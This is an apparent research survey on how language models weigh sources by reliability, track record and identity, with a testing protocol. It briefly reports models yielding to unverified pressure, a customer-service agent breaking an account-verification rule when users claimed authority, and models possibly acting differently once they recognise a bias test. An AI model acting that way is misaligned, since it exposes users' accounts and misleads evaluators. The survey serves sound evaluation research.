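If the prompt states how often a source is right, the model doesn't need to know anything else about the source to judge its reliability. Guo and colleagues tested this case with two small models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, on exam questions with four options. The prompt said that a predictor with a given accuracy had chosen one of the options. At 25% accuracy, which is chance, the predictor's choice should have no effect on the model's answer, and below 25% it should make the model less likely to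 choose that option.

Both models shifted towards the predictor's chosen option even when its stated accuracy was 0%, which should have ruled that option out. Raising the accuracy from 5% to 95% should have increased this shift by 5.89 in log-odds. It increased by 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma, about 25% and 7% of the correct amount.

The models could move away from an option when the prompt explicitly said it was wrong. When a professor said that the answer was not a certain option, the log-odds of that option fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. The models evidently had trouble inferring from a low percentage that they should do the same.

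Verbal warnings about a source reduced its influence more than low reliability percentages did, but models still trusted unreliable sources too much. A suggestion from the user's dog raised an option's log-odds by at least 2, which would take a 25% belief to about 71%. A suggestion from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" raised them by about 0.44, enough to take 25% to 34%. The researchers also placed suggestions inside an imitation search result and added an explicit warning not to trust it. The warning reduced the effect by one to two log-odds units, but the effect remained well above zero.

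Part of the effect may come from the mention of an option rather than from trust in the source. Yao and colleagues' base models shifted about as much when an unreliable stranger suggested an option as when the option was merely mentioned. Guo and colleagues' results fit that explanation, because the questions on which the dog shifted a model most tended to be the ones on which a friend did too, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.89 in three models. If mentioning an option is enough to make it more likely, source weighting is better measured by how much the effect changes with the stated accuracy, and both models did badly on that measure.

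Models this small take little compute to run hundreds of times per question, which the method required, but they are far weaker than the models most people use. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, tested larger models on 5,000 exam questions in English and four Indian languages. They first had each model answer with no hint, then told it that a source had chosen a particular wrong option, and counted how often it switched from a correct answer to that option. The table gives the switching rates for three stated levels of source accuracy and for a version that mentioned "a subject expert" instead.

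| Model | Right 20% of the time | Right 50% | Right 90% | Subject expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% | 37.0% |

Gemma's 58.6% isn't necessarily the worst result. The hints were all wrong, but the model had no way to know that, and a source that is right 90% of the time deserves a lot of weight. If the source's errors and the model's doubts are both spread evenly over the other options, the model should switch exactly when the source's reliability is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer. Gemma's rate would then be justified if it was less than 90% confident in 58.6% of its correct answers.

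On this reasoning, Qwen looks worst. Following the weakest source so often would make sense only if Qwen was less than 20% confident in more than a quarter of its correct answers, and the sources' stated accuracy made no visible difference to how often it followed them. GPT-5.4 also barely responded to the stated accuracy. That would be reasonable if it was more than 90% confident in about nine-tenths of its correct answers, which it may have been. But it got only 46% of all the questions right without a hint, so on average it would have gained a lot by following a source that was right 90% of the time.

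Every model followed the subject expert more often than the source with 90% accuracy, and Claude showed this preference most clearly. The preference is justified only if the expert is right more than 90% of the time. The label "expert" apparently influences models more than a stated accuracy rate, even though the rate describes reliability more precisely.

Ravikiran and Vohra say that their results show how models respond to stated reliability, not whether models defer too much. They turned off extended reasoning where they could and asked for a single letter, so models might respond differently if they worked through the question first. They also did not report how often models switched to the same wrong option after a neutral sentence, which makes rates as low as 1% or 2% hard to interpret.

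In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o science questions along with evidence that contained the right answer. The evidence came from either a reputable authority or a less reputable source, such as an anonymous online post. The models stated higher confidence when the evidence came from the authority, but they were not always more accurate.

### Records of past answers

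Real sources rarely come with a percentage showing how reliable they are. More often, a model might have a record of what a source said before. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) studied whether models use such records when they answer questions together with other models, called peers.

In the first experiment, one peer had been right in all five earlier rounds and another had always been wrong. The researchers trained two small models by rewarding correct final answers. For the test, they swapped the peers' roles, so the peer with the perfect record gave a wrong answer and the other gave a right one. A model that always followed the peer with the perfect record would now get everything wrong. The swap changed the models' accuracy by between −5 and +3 percentage points when they could read the peers' reasoning, and by between −11 and +8 when they saw only the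 answers. The models had learned to compare the current answers and largely ignore the records.

This could be sensible when the models can see the reasoning, since a good argument can make its author's record irrelevant. But the models did not check the arguments very well. When both peers were wrong, accuracy fell to between 20% and 49% with the reasoning shown, and to between 5% and 14% with only the answers shown. The models had apparently learned to pick the better of two answers but not to reject both.

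To address this, Zhou and colleagues made the model assess its peers first. In the first step, the model sees only the earlier rounds and describes each peer. In the second, it gets these descriptions, the new question and the peers' answers. The researchers also rewarded it for naming the more reliable peer in the first step. In tests where the small Qwen model saw only the peers' answers, this method raised its accuracy from 73% to 81% on maths and from 76% to 89% on programming. Giving the same reward without separating the steps lowered accuracy, because the model learned to guess the reliable peer from the current answers.

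Larger models could benefit from the two steps without extra training. In one test, three of four peers gave wrong answers with plausible reasoning, and the fourth was always right. Gemini 3 Flash answered 84% of 90 general questions correctly when it saw the peers' answers but no records, and 98% with the two steps. On 40 hard science questions, Gemini 3 Pro improved from 90% to 100%, a difference of only four questions. The gains were smaller and less consistent when the peers were ordinary models of different strengths.

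A model that uses track records properly will also lose accuracy when a good source goes wrong. After the role swap, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy dropped by more than 40%, which confirms that it was relying on the records. Zhou and colleagues warn that a trusted peer could later fail or be compromised. Their definition of a record leaves out the correct answers, so a model has to work out who was right. That is easy when one peer is always right and the model can answer the questions. A weak model comparing two fairly good peers would face the distortion described earlier, in which a poor judge mistakes agreement for reliability.

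The format of a track record matters as well. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied coin tosses, which are the same kind of data as a source's hits and misses. They gave models 64 tosses, either as a full list or as a count of heads and tails, then added 16 new tosses and measured how far the models' estimates moved. A smaller move means the model gave more weight to the old tosses. Both formats contain the same evidence about the coin, so the models should have treated each as worth 64 tosses. Across nine open models, they treated the list as worth between 20 and 53 tosses and the count as worth between 9 and 151.

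When three of the models reasoned first and wrote out the counts, the old evidence was worth 58 to 67 tosses in either format. Among newer models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both formats about the right weight, while GPT-6 Sol gave the count roughly half to three-quarters of the weight it gave the list. A developer who shortens "right, wrong, right, right" to "3 out of 4" might unintentionally change how much a model trusts a source.

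Li and colleagues also gave models a source's estimate of the coin's chance of landing heads, and said that the source had been accurate 95% or 55% of the time. A sensible reader would discount the less accurate source from the start, and drop its estimate if the tosses contradicted it. Of six models, only Qwen3 32B did both. The same model ignored stated accuracy in Ravikiran and Vohra's exam questions, so sensitivity to reliability seems to depend on the task as well as the model.

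### How far a record reaches

In the village experiment from *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, one informant had made 18 correct river forecasts out of 20 and another had made 10. All six models gave a new forecast more credence when it came from the better forecaster, by between 15.5 and 41.1 points out of 100. Laplace's rule gives a difference of about 36 points for a forecast that started at 50%, so some models were close to the right difference and others gave the records too little weight.

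Five of the models also applied the record to hidden natural causes, such as whether conditions in the goat pens had caused a fever. The better forecaster gained 18 to 30 points on these claims. GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3 gave about as much extra credence for fevers as for the river, which seems too generous because forecasting floods takes no medical knowledge. Llama 3.3 70B gave the better forecaster no advantage even on other facts about the same river.

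For spiritual causes, such as spirits from a burial ground, the same five models gave the better forecaster an advantage of at most 6 points. They may have treated a forecaster's record on the river as irrelevant to spirits. Or the claims may have started too low for any endorsement to move them much, since the models gave them between 0 and 7 points without one.

The low starting belief does not seem to be the whole explanation. A source that is 86% reliable on a subject should raise a 5% belief to 25%, though it would hardly move a belief of almost exactly zero. The experiment also checked this by having the models answer as residents of a village where spirits exist. The spiritual claims then started much higher, but Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 still gave the better forecaster only 5 to 9 points on them, compared with about 25 on natural causes. DeepSeek showed a smaller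 gap. Qwen3.5 27B, which had started at zero, now applied the forecaster's record about equally to both kinds of claim.

The forecaster's explanation of the record also affected the models' trust. When the better forecaster credited a river spirit instead of a measuring post, the advantage on natural causes fell by about 5 to 18 points in every model. Some of this drop is reasonable, because someone who reads a measuring post has shown an ability that might be useful elsewhere. Haiku and Qwen reduced the advantage about as much when the forecaster claimed only an intuitive sense of the river, so the lack of a checkable method may have had more effect than the spirit. But GPT-5's advantage of 11.5 points became a disadvantage of 4.7. It believed a person with 18 correct forecasts slightly less than a person with 10, which is hard to justify from the record.

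### The model's own competence

How far a model should defer to a source depends on the model's own accuracy as well as the source's reliability. Someone who is guessing should listen to a source that is right 70% of the time, but someone who knows the answer can ignore it.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* makes this precise with three measurements of a model's accuracy on a kind of question. G is its accuracy alone, P₊ its accuracy after seeing a correct suggestion, and P₋ its accuracy after seeing a wrong one. Consulting a source helps if the source's reliability is above

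(G − P₋) / (P₊ − P₋).

Suppose a weak model is right 50% of the time alone, 90% after a correct suggestion and 30% after a wrong one. It gains from any source that is right more than 33% of the time. A strong model with figures of 95%, 99% and 75% gains only if the source is right more than 83% of the time. A source that is right 70% of the time would raise the weak model's accuracy from 50% to 72% and lower the strong model's from 95% to 92%. (The same formula gives the 48% that a physician had to exceed to help the small DeepSeek model with medical questions.)

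The paper tested 12 models in more than ten million trials and found that the same evidence can help weaker models and harm stronger ones. A developer therefore can't set one correct level of deference to a source for every model. An ideal reasoner would never do worse on average, because it could keep its own answer whenever the source was less reliable than its own judgment. Actual models give their first answers too little weight. In arithmetic, they gave them between 0.20 and 0.65 of the weight that Bayes' rule requires.

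Models can also adopt an answer that they recognise as wrong. On logic problems, they accepted 93% to 100% of the suggestions that they had correctly rejected when asked to check them separately. The site ratings in Learn2Discern showed a milder version of the same problem. In both cases, the models could assess the evidence but did not base their answers on that assessment.

A model is also more likely to accept a source's mistake if it tends to make the same mistake itself. For example, if a calculator gives 137 for 4×28+15 instead of 127, a model prone to that error is more likely to accept the answer than an equally wrong number it would never have produced. Sources that share a model's typical errors are therefore more harmful to it than their overall reliability suggests. This is a reason for caution when models consult other models with similar training.

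GPT-5's low source discernment in Learn2Discern may also partly reflect justified confidence. It kept 92% of its correct answers, and in those cases neither reliable nor unreliable sites changed its answer. This explanation doesn't work for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which abandoned 47% of its correct answers and was still almost unaffected by which site the information came from.

Ideally, models would rely on sources most where they know least. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that when models started with a wrong answer, their updates were more likely to improve it on question sets where the models were already accurate. The models were also nearly twice as accurate about members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as about other countries. Users asking about poorer countries would therefore gain the most from a model that could tell good sources from bad ones.

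### Equal trust can still be wrong

A model that ignores reliability may treat every source alike. Suppose it treats each source as if it were right 70% of the time, and so shifts its log-odds by 0.85 toward whatever the source claims. A source that is right 90% of the time should shift them by 2.20, so it gets a credibility deficit, while one that is right 50% of the time shouldn't shift them at all, so it gets a credibility excess. This is a serious mistake, but it isn't prejudice, because it doesn't depend on who the sources are.

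Prejudice can lead a model to trust equally reliable sources to different degrees. The slight preference for popular sites in Learn2Discern is a partial example, since the sites' reliability scores don't fully justify it. The test included no track records, so it can't show whether such evidence would correct the preference.

The two faults are worse together. In the earlier gas leak example, a model that ignored residents' records would never close the initial gap between the two groups, however accurate the lower-rated group's reports were. Models that use records can close such a gap, and in the urn game they largely did once they could see which reports were true.

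Telling a model to pay more attention to reliability could make prejudice worse. When Ashkinaze and colleagues' prompt asked for a reliability rating first, changes in the models' judgments followed the models' own ratings much more closely than the outside scores. If a model underrates sources from a certain country, the same instruction may make it act on that error more consistently. A developer can reduce this risk by putting checked records of sources' reliability in the prompt, but only if the model uses them.

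## How can one test whether a model's trust follows track records?

A tester can invent sources, pair any name with any track record, and see whether the name or the record affects how much the model trusts a source. Real sources work poorly for this test because each name already comes with a record.

### Setting up the test

The protocol below needs only a model, a list of claims and a way to ask the same question many times.

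1. Write about 100 yes/no claims that the model cannot know or look up, such as whether a fictional town's footbridge opened before 1950. Ask about each one with no source, and keep those to which the model gives a probability between 10% and 90%.
2. Invent sources with checked records, such as 900 correct statements about local history out of 1,000. Use at least three levels, for example 50%, 60% and 90%.
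3. Choose the identity labels to compare, such as two nationalities, and combine every label with every record.
4. Add control sources with the same records, some with no description and some with an irrelevant one, such as being left-handed.
5. Put each combination in a separate conversation and change nothing else. Have the source answer yes to half of the claims and no to the other half.
6. Convert the model's probability for the source's answer to log-odds, subtract the log-odds it gave that answer in the blind condition, and average over the claims.

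A model that weights sources correctly will shift its log-odds by log(r/(1−r)) when a source with reliability r makes a claim. The shift is 0 for a source with a 50% record, 0.41 for 60% and 2.20 for 90%.

The model needs a reason to believe the record. In their coin experiments, Li and colleagues told models that a source's reports on "independently checked previous forecasting tasks" had been accurate 95% or 55% of the time. This wording rules out that the source wrote its own record, and the record covers the same kind of claim the model has to judge.

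A 50% record is useful because any shift in the model's judgment must come from something other than the record, such as the mere mention of an answer. Testing only a good record can be misleading. When a predictor had a stated accuracy of 95% on four-option questions, the small Qwen model that Guo and colleagues tested shifted by 3.99, close to the correct 4.04. But it still shifted by 2.70 when the stated accuracy was 25%, where the correct shift was 0.

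Guo and colleagues estimated each probability by having the model reason and answer up to 500 times, then counting its answers. With 200 answers per claim and condition, one claim's shift has a standard error of about 0.2, which could easily hide a real difference between labels. Averaging over 100 claims reduces the error to about 0.02, but requires 20,000 answers per condition. The shift also varies widely between claims, so every condition should use the same ones.

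Asking a model which source is more reliable takes less work than testing its choices, but it does not show whether the model uses that knowledge. Zhang and colleagues gave models two sources that disagreed, then swapped the sources' track records. Five models identified the better record at least 98% of the time, but the swap changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 100 percentage points, Grok 4.3's by 73, Claude Opus 4.7's by 33, GPT-5.4's by 6 and Qwen3.8 27B's by 0.

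Even GPT-6 Sol's result does not show that it gave the records the right weight. A model that always sides with the source that has the better record would score 100 whether the records were 90% and 60% or 61% and 60%. Measuring the log-odds of the model's answers would show whether it treats these two cases differently.

The result also depends on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested two other Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Once the evidence was organised into a structured list, adding an explicit principle for weighing it raised the effect of swapping the records by 39 points in one model and 47 in the other. A developer should therefore run the test with the prompt the finished product will use.

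### A worked example

Suppose a tester compares labels A and B, with records of 90% or 60% over 1,000 checked claims, and gets these average shifts:

| Record | Correct shift | Shift for A | Shift for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The record effect is the average shift for the 90% sources minus the average for the 60% sources, or 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.6. It should be 2.20 − 0.41 = 1.79, so the model responds to records about a third as strongly as it should.

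The identity effect is the average shift for A minus the average for B, or 1.3 − 0.9 = 0.4. It should be 0, because the records are equal. The model is therefore both insensitive to reliability and prejudiced. Being from A rather than B raises trust in a source two-thirds as much as having a 90% record rather than a 60% one.

Converting the shifts back into reliabilities shows that the track records have little effect on the model's trust. The model treats the 60% source from A as if it were right 73% of the time, and the 90% source from B as if it were right 77% of the time.

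These errors can reverse a conclusion. Suppose the 90% source from B reports that a bridge is open, while two 60% sources from A independently report that it is closed. A hearer who starts undecided should end up 80% confident that the bridge is open, since 2.20 is more than 0.41 + 0.41. If the model adds up its own shifts, 1.2 against 1.0 + 1.0, it will put the chance that the bridge is open at 31%.

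A test of average trust would miss most of this. The four shifts average 1.1, not far below the correct average of 1.3.

The controls could change the interpretation. If left-handed sources also got 0.4 less than sources with no description, and B got no less than left-handed sources, the model would seem to be discounting any source with an unexpected detail. That would still be unjustified, but not specific to B. Arnold and colleagues included such descriptions in the urn game because they expected even a trivial detail to make models decline more reports. Declined reports should be counted separately here too, since an average can hide them.

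If the identity effect is close to 0, the tester still has to decide how small an effect is negligible. A small test can miss a real difference, so a result that is not statistically significant is not enough to show that there is none. Arnold and colleagues set a margin of 0.05 on their trust scale from 0 to 1 and tested whether the data ruled out a larger gap. A tester should choose such a margin before seeing the results.

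### What a label swap leaves open

A simple label swap would leave out the track records and compare only A with B. Suppose the model's log-odds shifted by 1.39 for A and 0.85 for B. These shifts would be correct if the sources in A were right 80% of the time on average and those in B 70%. They would also fit a model that was mistaken about the averages, or one that knew the groups were equally reliable and penalised B anyway.

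Bohren and colleagues call this an *identification problem*, because different causes produce the same data. In their mathematical model of hiring, each curve joins all the combinations of beliefs and preferences that would produce the same gap in how an employer treats two groups. An experiment that sends out identical CVs under different names can reveal which curve an employer is on, but not where on it.

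Knowing how two groups really perform is not enough to tell whether an employer who favours one dislikes the other or is wrong about how well it performs. If the groups perform equally well, a researcher might attribute the favouritism to dislike when it could come from a mistaken belief. If the difference in treatment matches a real difference in performance, the researcher might find no dislike, but the employer could be underestimating the performance gap and treating the lower-performing group worse out of dislike as well.

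Bohren and colleagues suggest asking employers for their beliefs, giving them accurate information, or showing them more evidence about each person. The extra evidence has to be of the same kind, such as more customer reviews. Adding an education history to a test score would not work, because an employer may also believe that education means different things for different groups.

For a language model, longer records are probably the best of these options. The tester can make a record as long as they like, and the gap in trust that group averages could justify shrinks as the record grows. Asking the model about its beliefs is less reliable, since models often don't act on the reliability ratings they give. The table assumes that the group averages really are 80% and 70%, that they count as much as ten checked claims, and that both sources have been right 90% of the time.

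| Record | Correct shift for A | Correct shift for B | Justified gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| 9 out of 10 | 1.73 | 1.39 | 0.35 |
| 90 out of 100 | 2.10 | 2.01 | 0.09 |
| 900 out of 1,000 | 2.19 | 2.18 | 0.01 |

Real group averages could explain most of the 0.4 identity effect in the worked example with ten checked claims, but almost none of it with 1,000, unless the model assumed that the members of each group were implausibly alike. Prejudice is defined partly by its resistance to evidence, and running the test with track records of several lengths can reveal that resistance, for example if the gap stays at 0.4 from ten claims to 1,000.

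The remaining alternative explanation would be that the model treats B's records as less trustworthy, perhaps on the assumption that B's checkers are more lenient. The tester can make this less likely by stating that the same people checked both sources by the same method.

Measuring the model's belief is also better than measuring a decision based on it. *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination* (Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues, 2025) shows that better information about workers affects their average pay in two ways. It corrects mistaken views of a group, which raises pay if employers had underrated the group and lowers it if they had overrated it. It also helps employers match workers to suitable tasks, which never lowers average pay. A pay gap between equally skilled groups reflects both effects, so better information narrows it only under certain conditions.

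### Outcome tests

Sometimes a tester cannot run an experiment and has only a log of what a system decided and what turned out to be true. Researchers who study lending and policing often face this problem. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) describes the two usual methods. A *benchmark test* compares how often each group gets a favourable decision, and is unreliable if the groups differ in a relevant way that the researcher did not measure. An *outcome test*, which Gary Becker introduced, compares how the favourable decisions turned out for each group. If Black borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers, for example, the bank may have lent only to exceptionally reliable Black applicants.

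A newsroom could use an outcome test on a model that forwards readers' tips when it rates them at least 50% likely to be true. If forwarded tips from group B turn out to be true more often than those from group A, the model may have held group B's tips to a higher standard.

But outcome tests have a well-known flaw. They average over everyone who got a favourable decision, including people far above the threshold. In Gaebler and Goel's invented example, a bank lends to every applicant who is at least 50% likely to repay. One group's borrowers repay 71% of the time and the other's 64%, because more applicants in the first group are nearly certain to repay. An outcome test would find discrimination against the first group, although the bank applied one standard to everybody.

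Both tests can suggest bias against the wrong group at the same time. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) describes two invented groups of drivers, red and blue. Police search blue drivers who are at least 25% likely to be guilty and red drivers who are at least 30% likely to be. It is easier to tell which blue drivers are guilty, so police search blue drivers less often than red ones but find contraband in a larger share of those searches. Both results suggest bias against red drivers, although police apply the lower standard of suspicion to blue drivers.

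Gaebler and Goel prove that at least one of the two tests must be right if one group's share of the people at each level of probability steadily rises, or steadily falls, as the probability increases. Under this condition, a finding of discrimination is reliable when both tests agree. The condition held approximately in their data on lending, law school applicants, bail and policing. They applied the combined test to 2.8 million police stops in California and found widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

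The condition can fail when one group is easier to judge, as in the example of the drivers. This is a concern with language models because they know much more about some countries than others, so their probabilities for tips from a well-documented country may lie closer to 0% and 100%.

A tester who can see the model's probabilities can do better by comparing tips that the model rated equally likely. If the model gave a set of tips from each group a 60% chance of being true, and 60% of A's but 75% of B's were true, it underrated B's tips. This comparison does not depend on how many tips were far above the threshold. It still cannot show whether the model was mistaken about B or penalised B for some other reason.

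### Discernment and readiness to yield

A model may appear to weigh sources badly when its only fault is that it gives way too easily, or not easily enough. *Signal detection theory*, a way of analysing yes/no decisions under uncertainty, separates a model's readiness to give way from its ability to tell correct claims from incorrect ones. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues used it in *Correction or Manipulation?* (October 2026) to study seven models whose users disagreed with them.

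The calculation starts with two rates. The *hit rate*, H, is how often the model gives way when the user is right, and the *false-alarm rate*, F, is how often it gives way when the user is wrong. The function z converts each rate to a position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

A higher d′ means that the model is better at distinguishing good corrections from bad ones. The model tends to accept corrections when c is negative and to reject them when c is positive.

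Suppose one model gives way to 90% of correct users and 70% of incorrect ones, while another gives way to 30% and 10%. Both have a d′ of 0.76, so they are equally good at telling the two kinds of user apart. The second looks much more resistant to manipulation only because it gives way less often to both kinds. This difference appears in c, which is −0.90 for the first model and +0.90 for the second.

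Basta and colleagues first found questions that each model consistently got right and others that it consistently got wrong. A simulated user then pressed the model to accept a wrong answer to the questions it got right and the right answer to those it got wrong. The user simply disagreed, claimed authority, repeated the demand or cited a textbook, but never gave an argument. In a control condition, the user only asked the model to double-check.

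The two GPT-6 models gave way to incorrect users in at most 25% of conversations and had a d′ between 1.5 and 1.8. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three Ministral models gave way to incorrect users in 53% to 97% of conversations, with a d′ below 0.9. These weaker models also accepted at least 79% of correct challenges, so they would score well on a test that measured only whether models accept corrections.

Citing a textbook made five of the seven models more likely to give way: both GPT-6 models, DeepSeek and the two larger Ministral models. It also made DeepSeek and all three Ministral models worse at telling correct users from incorrect ones. This decline is more striking because the textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that recognised the real ones would have had a useful clue.

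Instructions mostly changed how readily models gave way to users. Basta and colleagues told three models to change an answer only if an argument or fact survived re-examination. When users claimed authority, the rate at which Llama 3.3 70B gave way fell from 97% to 11% for incorrect users, but also from 99% to 38% for correct ones. GPT-6 Luna became more reluctant to give way to anyone, without getting better at telling who was right.

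Basta and colleagues assume that a careful model should give no weight to a claim of authority it cannot verify. This seems too strict, since people who claim to be doctors probably know more medicine than average. Their d′ also compares different sets of questions, and the questions a model consistently gets wrong may be harder for it to reconsider.

In the worked example, if the model's four shifts were all 0.7 larger, it would yield more to every source, but its record effect would still be 0.6 and its identity effect 0.4. Making a model more sceptical of sources in general would therefore fix neither fault.

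A test of a model's answers may also fail to predict its actions. In a second experiment, the models acted as customer-service agents who were allowed to change an account's email address only after the system had verified the user. Five models never broke this rule, including Llama, which had abandoned nearly all of its correct answers under pressure. Ministral 3B broke it in 58 of 672 conversations without valid verification, and in 45 of those 58 the user had claimed authority.

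### Ways the test can mislead

A prejudiced model can seem to treat two sources equally if it is nearly certain of its answer from the start. If it starts at 99%, a correct log-odds shift of 2.20 takes it only to 99.9%, and 200 sampled answers would barely show the difference. Guo and colleagues found that average shifts were fairly constant when the model started between 10% and 90%, but appeared smaller near certainty. Signal detection has the same problem. Llama gave way so often to both kinds of user that Basta and colleagues could not reliably estimate its d′.

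Asking a model to state a probability takes less computation than sampling its answers, but stated probabilities tend to cluster near 0% and 100%. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked models how likely a statement about an everyday scene was before and after they learned something new. For three models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, between 25% and 42% of the answers were at most 5% or at least 95%. Asking for five weighted estimates and averaging them cut this share to between 4% and 14%. But it also made two small models change their answers less in response to the new information, by 43% and 68%. GPT-6.1 Sol's answers changed only about a tenth less, so the method may suit stronger models better.

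The wording of a report can matter as well. Jhang introduced the same information with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 setups, the second version moved the model less in the right direction, by 2 to 9 percentage points. It is reasonable to give hearsay less weight, but a report from an unnamed person is seldom evidence for the opposite. Yet in the setups where Jhang reported how often models moved in the wrong direction, they did so more often with the second version. The rate rose from 16% to 22% for the small model OLMo-2 and from 9% to 12% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

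A tester who writes "A found" but "B claims" could mistake an effect of the wording for an effect of the source's identity. All sources should get the same wording, and repeating the test with several wordings helps. Li and colleagues rotated four, including "a source reports" and "according to a source".

The blind answer is only the model's starting point, so it is another mistake to treat it as correct and every departure from it as bias. If a source with a 90% record makes a claim, a model that stays at its blind answer has ignored good evidence. Errors in the blind answer do not affect the record effect or the identity effect, because the blind answer cancels out when the tester subtracts one shift from another. They do affect each shift by itself. If the blind estimate for a claim is too low, every source will seem to move the model too far. Guo and colleagues therefore compared sources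 using separate halves of their blind samples.

Models may also recognise the test. A prompt that gives a source's race and exact record for no obvious reason looks like an experiment on bias, so a model could behave more fairly than in ordinary use. Some models clearly notice the race label. In one version of the urn game, the first-round explanations included a fairness disclaimer in 37% of sessions with a Black pupil.

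Making the game more formal also changed behaviour. Without scoring, 23% of Claude Fable 5.1's sessions ended in a refusal when participants were described as Black, and 7% when they were described as white. When Arnold and colleagues told the model that its trust would be scored, no sessions ended in a refusal. In a pilot, one sentence warning that answers near 0.5 would lose points moved the trust given to a Black participant from 0.5 to 1.0, so the researchers dropped that sentence from the draft prompt.

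No invented test can fully rule out this problem. A tester can make it less likely by showing only one source per conversation and placing the label somewhere natural, such as an email signature. Comparing the results with logs from ordinary use also helps. If the model treats A and B equally in the test but not in matched cases from the logs, the test result deserves less trust.

### Who decides the record?

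With invented sources, the tester decides who was right. For real sources, somebody has to check the claims, and people may dispute the result.

Researchers who study news often rely on ratings of whole websites. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* describes two of the main rating systems. The company NewsGuard scores sites out of 100 on nine criteria, including whether they publish false content, correct their errors and separate news from opinion. The study counts sites that score below 60 as unreliable. Media Bias/Fact Check rates factual reporting on a ten-point scale.

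Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of expert ratings of news sites and found that they generally correlated highly. This makes it unlikely that a result depends on one organisation's opinion. But raters can share a mistake, especially if they have similar backgrounds or read each other's work.

These ratings are also not strictly track records, since a site could separate news from opinion perfectly and still get many facts wrong. A NewsGuard score combines nine criteria, so a score of 90 does not mean that 90% of a site's claims are true, and it cannot go into the formula for the correct shift. One can use the scores only to test whether a model trusts higher-rated sites more.

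Fact-checkers' verdicts are closer to a track record, but fact-checkers tend to choose claims that look doubtful. Suppose a politician makes 1,000 claims, of which 970 are true, and a fact-checker examines the 50 most suspicious and finds 30 of them false. The published record would show 40% accuracy, although the politician was accurate 97% of the time. A fair record would have to cover all of the claims or a random sample of them.

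Neutral ratings can also affect political groups unequally. In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Nature, 2024), Mosleh and colleagues studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users around the 2020 US election. Twitter later suspended far more of the conservative users than the liberal ones, but the conservative users had also shared many more links to low-quality news sites. This was true even when politically balanced groups of ordinary people, or groups of only Republicans, rated the sites' quality. Mosleh and colleagues conclude that a neutral policy against misinformation would probably still have penalised conservatives more often.

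*Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* later found a similar result. It used existing site ratings to classify posts on seven social media platforms in early 2024, and found lower-quality news on the platforms with more conservative users.

The Republican raters' judgments are the strongest part of this evidence because a liberal bias among experts cannot explain them. They do not show that every rating is fair, and someone who thinks the experts are biased could still object to where the experts draw the line between reliable and unreliable, or to a particular site's score.

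The protocol can show whether a model trusts conservative outlets less only because their records are worse. If so, the difference in trust will disappear when the records are equal, and any difference that remains is a reaction to the political label. The protocol cannot show whether the real records are accurate. To check those, a tester can use claims that events later settle, such as election results, forecasts and company earnings, where people of different politics usually accept the same answer. Where no such claims exist, the tester can repeat the analysis with several sets of ratings, including some from politically balanced groups, to at least see whether the conclusion depends on who did the rating.

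## When should a model judge a claim without knowing its source?

A developer could hide identity labels from a model that reacts badly to them. But this would also hide any evidence the source provides, and a well-known theorem implies that an ideal reasoner should never want evidence hidden from it.

### The value of free information

In 1957, the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why people prefer a probability based on more evidence. Someone betting on a horse could work out its chances from the jockey alone or from the jockey and many other facts, and both calculations could be correct for the evidence they include. The statistician I. J. Good answered him with a proof in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) explains the proof and traces earlier versions of the idea to Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and L. J. Savage.

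Suppose a reasoner has to choose an act and can first make an observation at no cost. Without the observation, it has to choose one act for every possible result. With it, the reasoner can choose the best act for each result, and it can still choose the same act every time if that is best. Its expected gain therefore cannot fall, and it rises if some result would change the choice. In symbols, let g(k, j) be the value of act j if the result is k, multiplied by the probability of k. Then

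Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j).

In the bridge example, suppose the bridge is closed on one day in ten. Driving to a closed bridge wastes 60 minutes, and the detour adds 10. Half of the reports the driver's model receives come from the road agency, which is right 99% of the time, and half come from an anonymous account that is no better than a coin toss. If the model can't see who made a report, it does best by following every report, and the driver loses an average of 4.6 minutes a day. If it can see the sources, it can follow the agency and ignore the account, which reduces the average loss to 3.6 minutes.

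A model that is shown the sources but gives them equal weight does no better than one that isn't shown them. If a model follows the account and ignores the agency, the driver loses 7.0 minutes, compared with 6.0 minutes if the model ignores all reports.

Good's theorem assumes that the reasoner makes no such mistakes. As Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge*, the reasoner must be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly and then choose the best act. He imagines a captor who is about to put a worm in a prisoner's brain. The worm will make the prisoner believe the opposite of whatever he observes, so he has a good reason to refuse free information. A developer has a similar reason to withhold source labels from a model that handles them badly.

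The observation must also leave the situation unchanged. Skyrms gives the example of a film in which the comedian Lou Costello has to keep a match dry and checks whether it is dry by lighting it.

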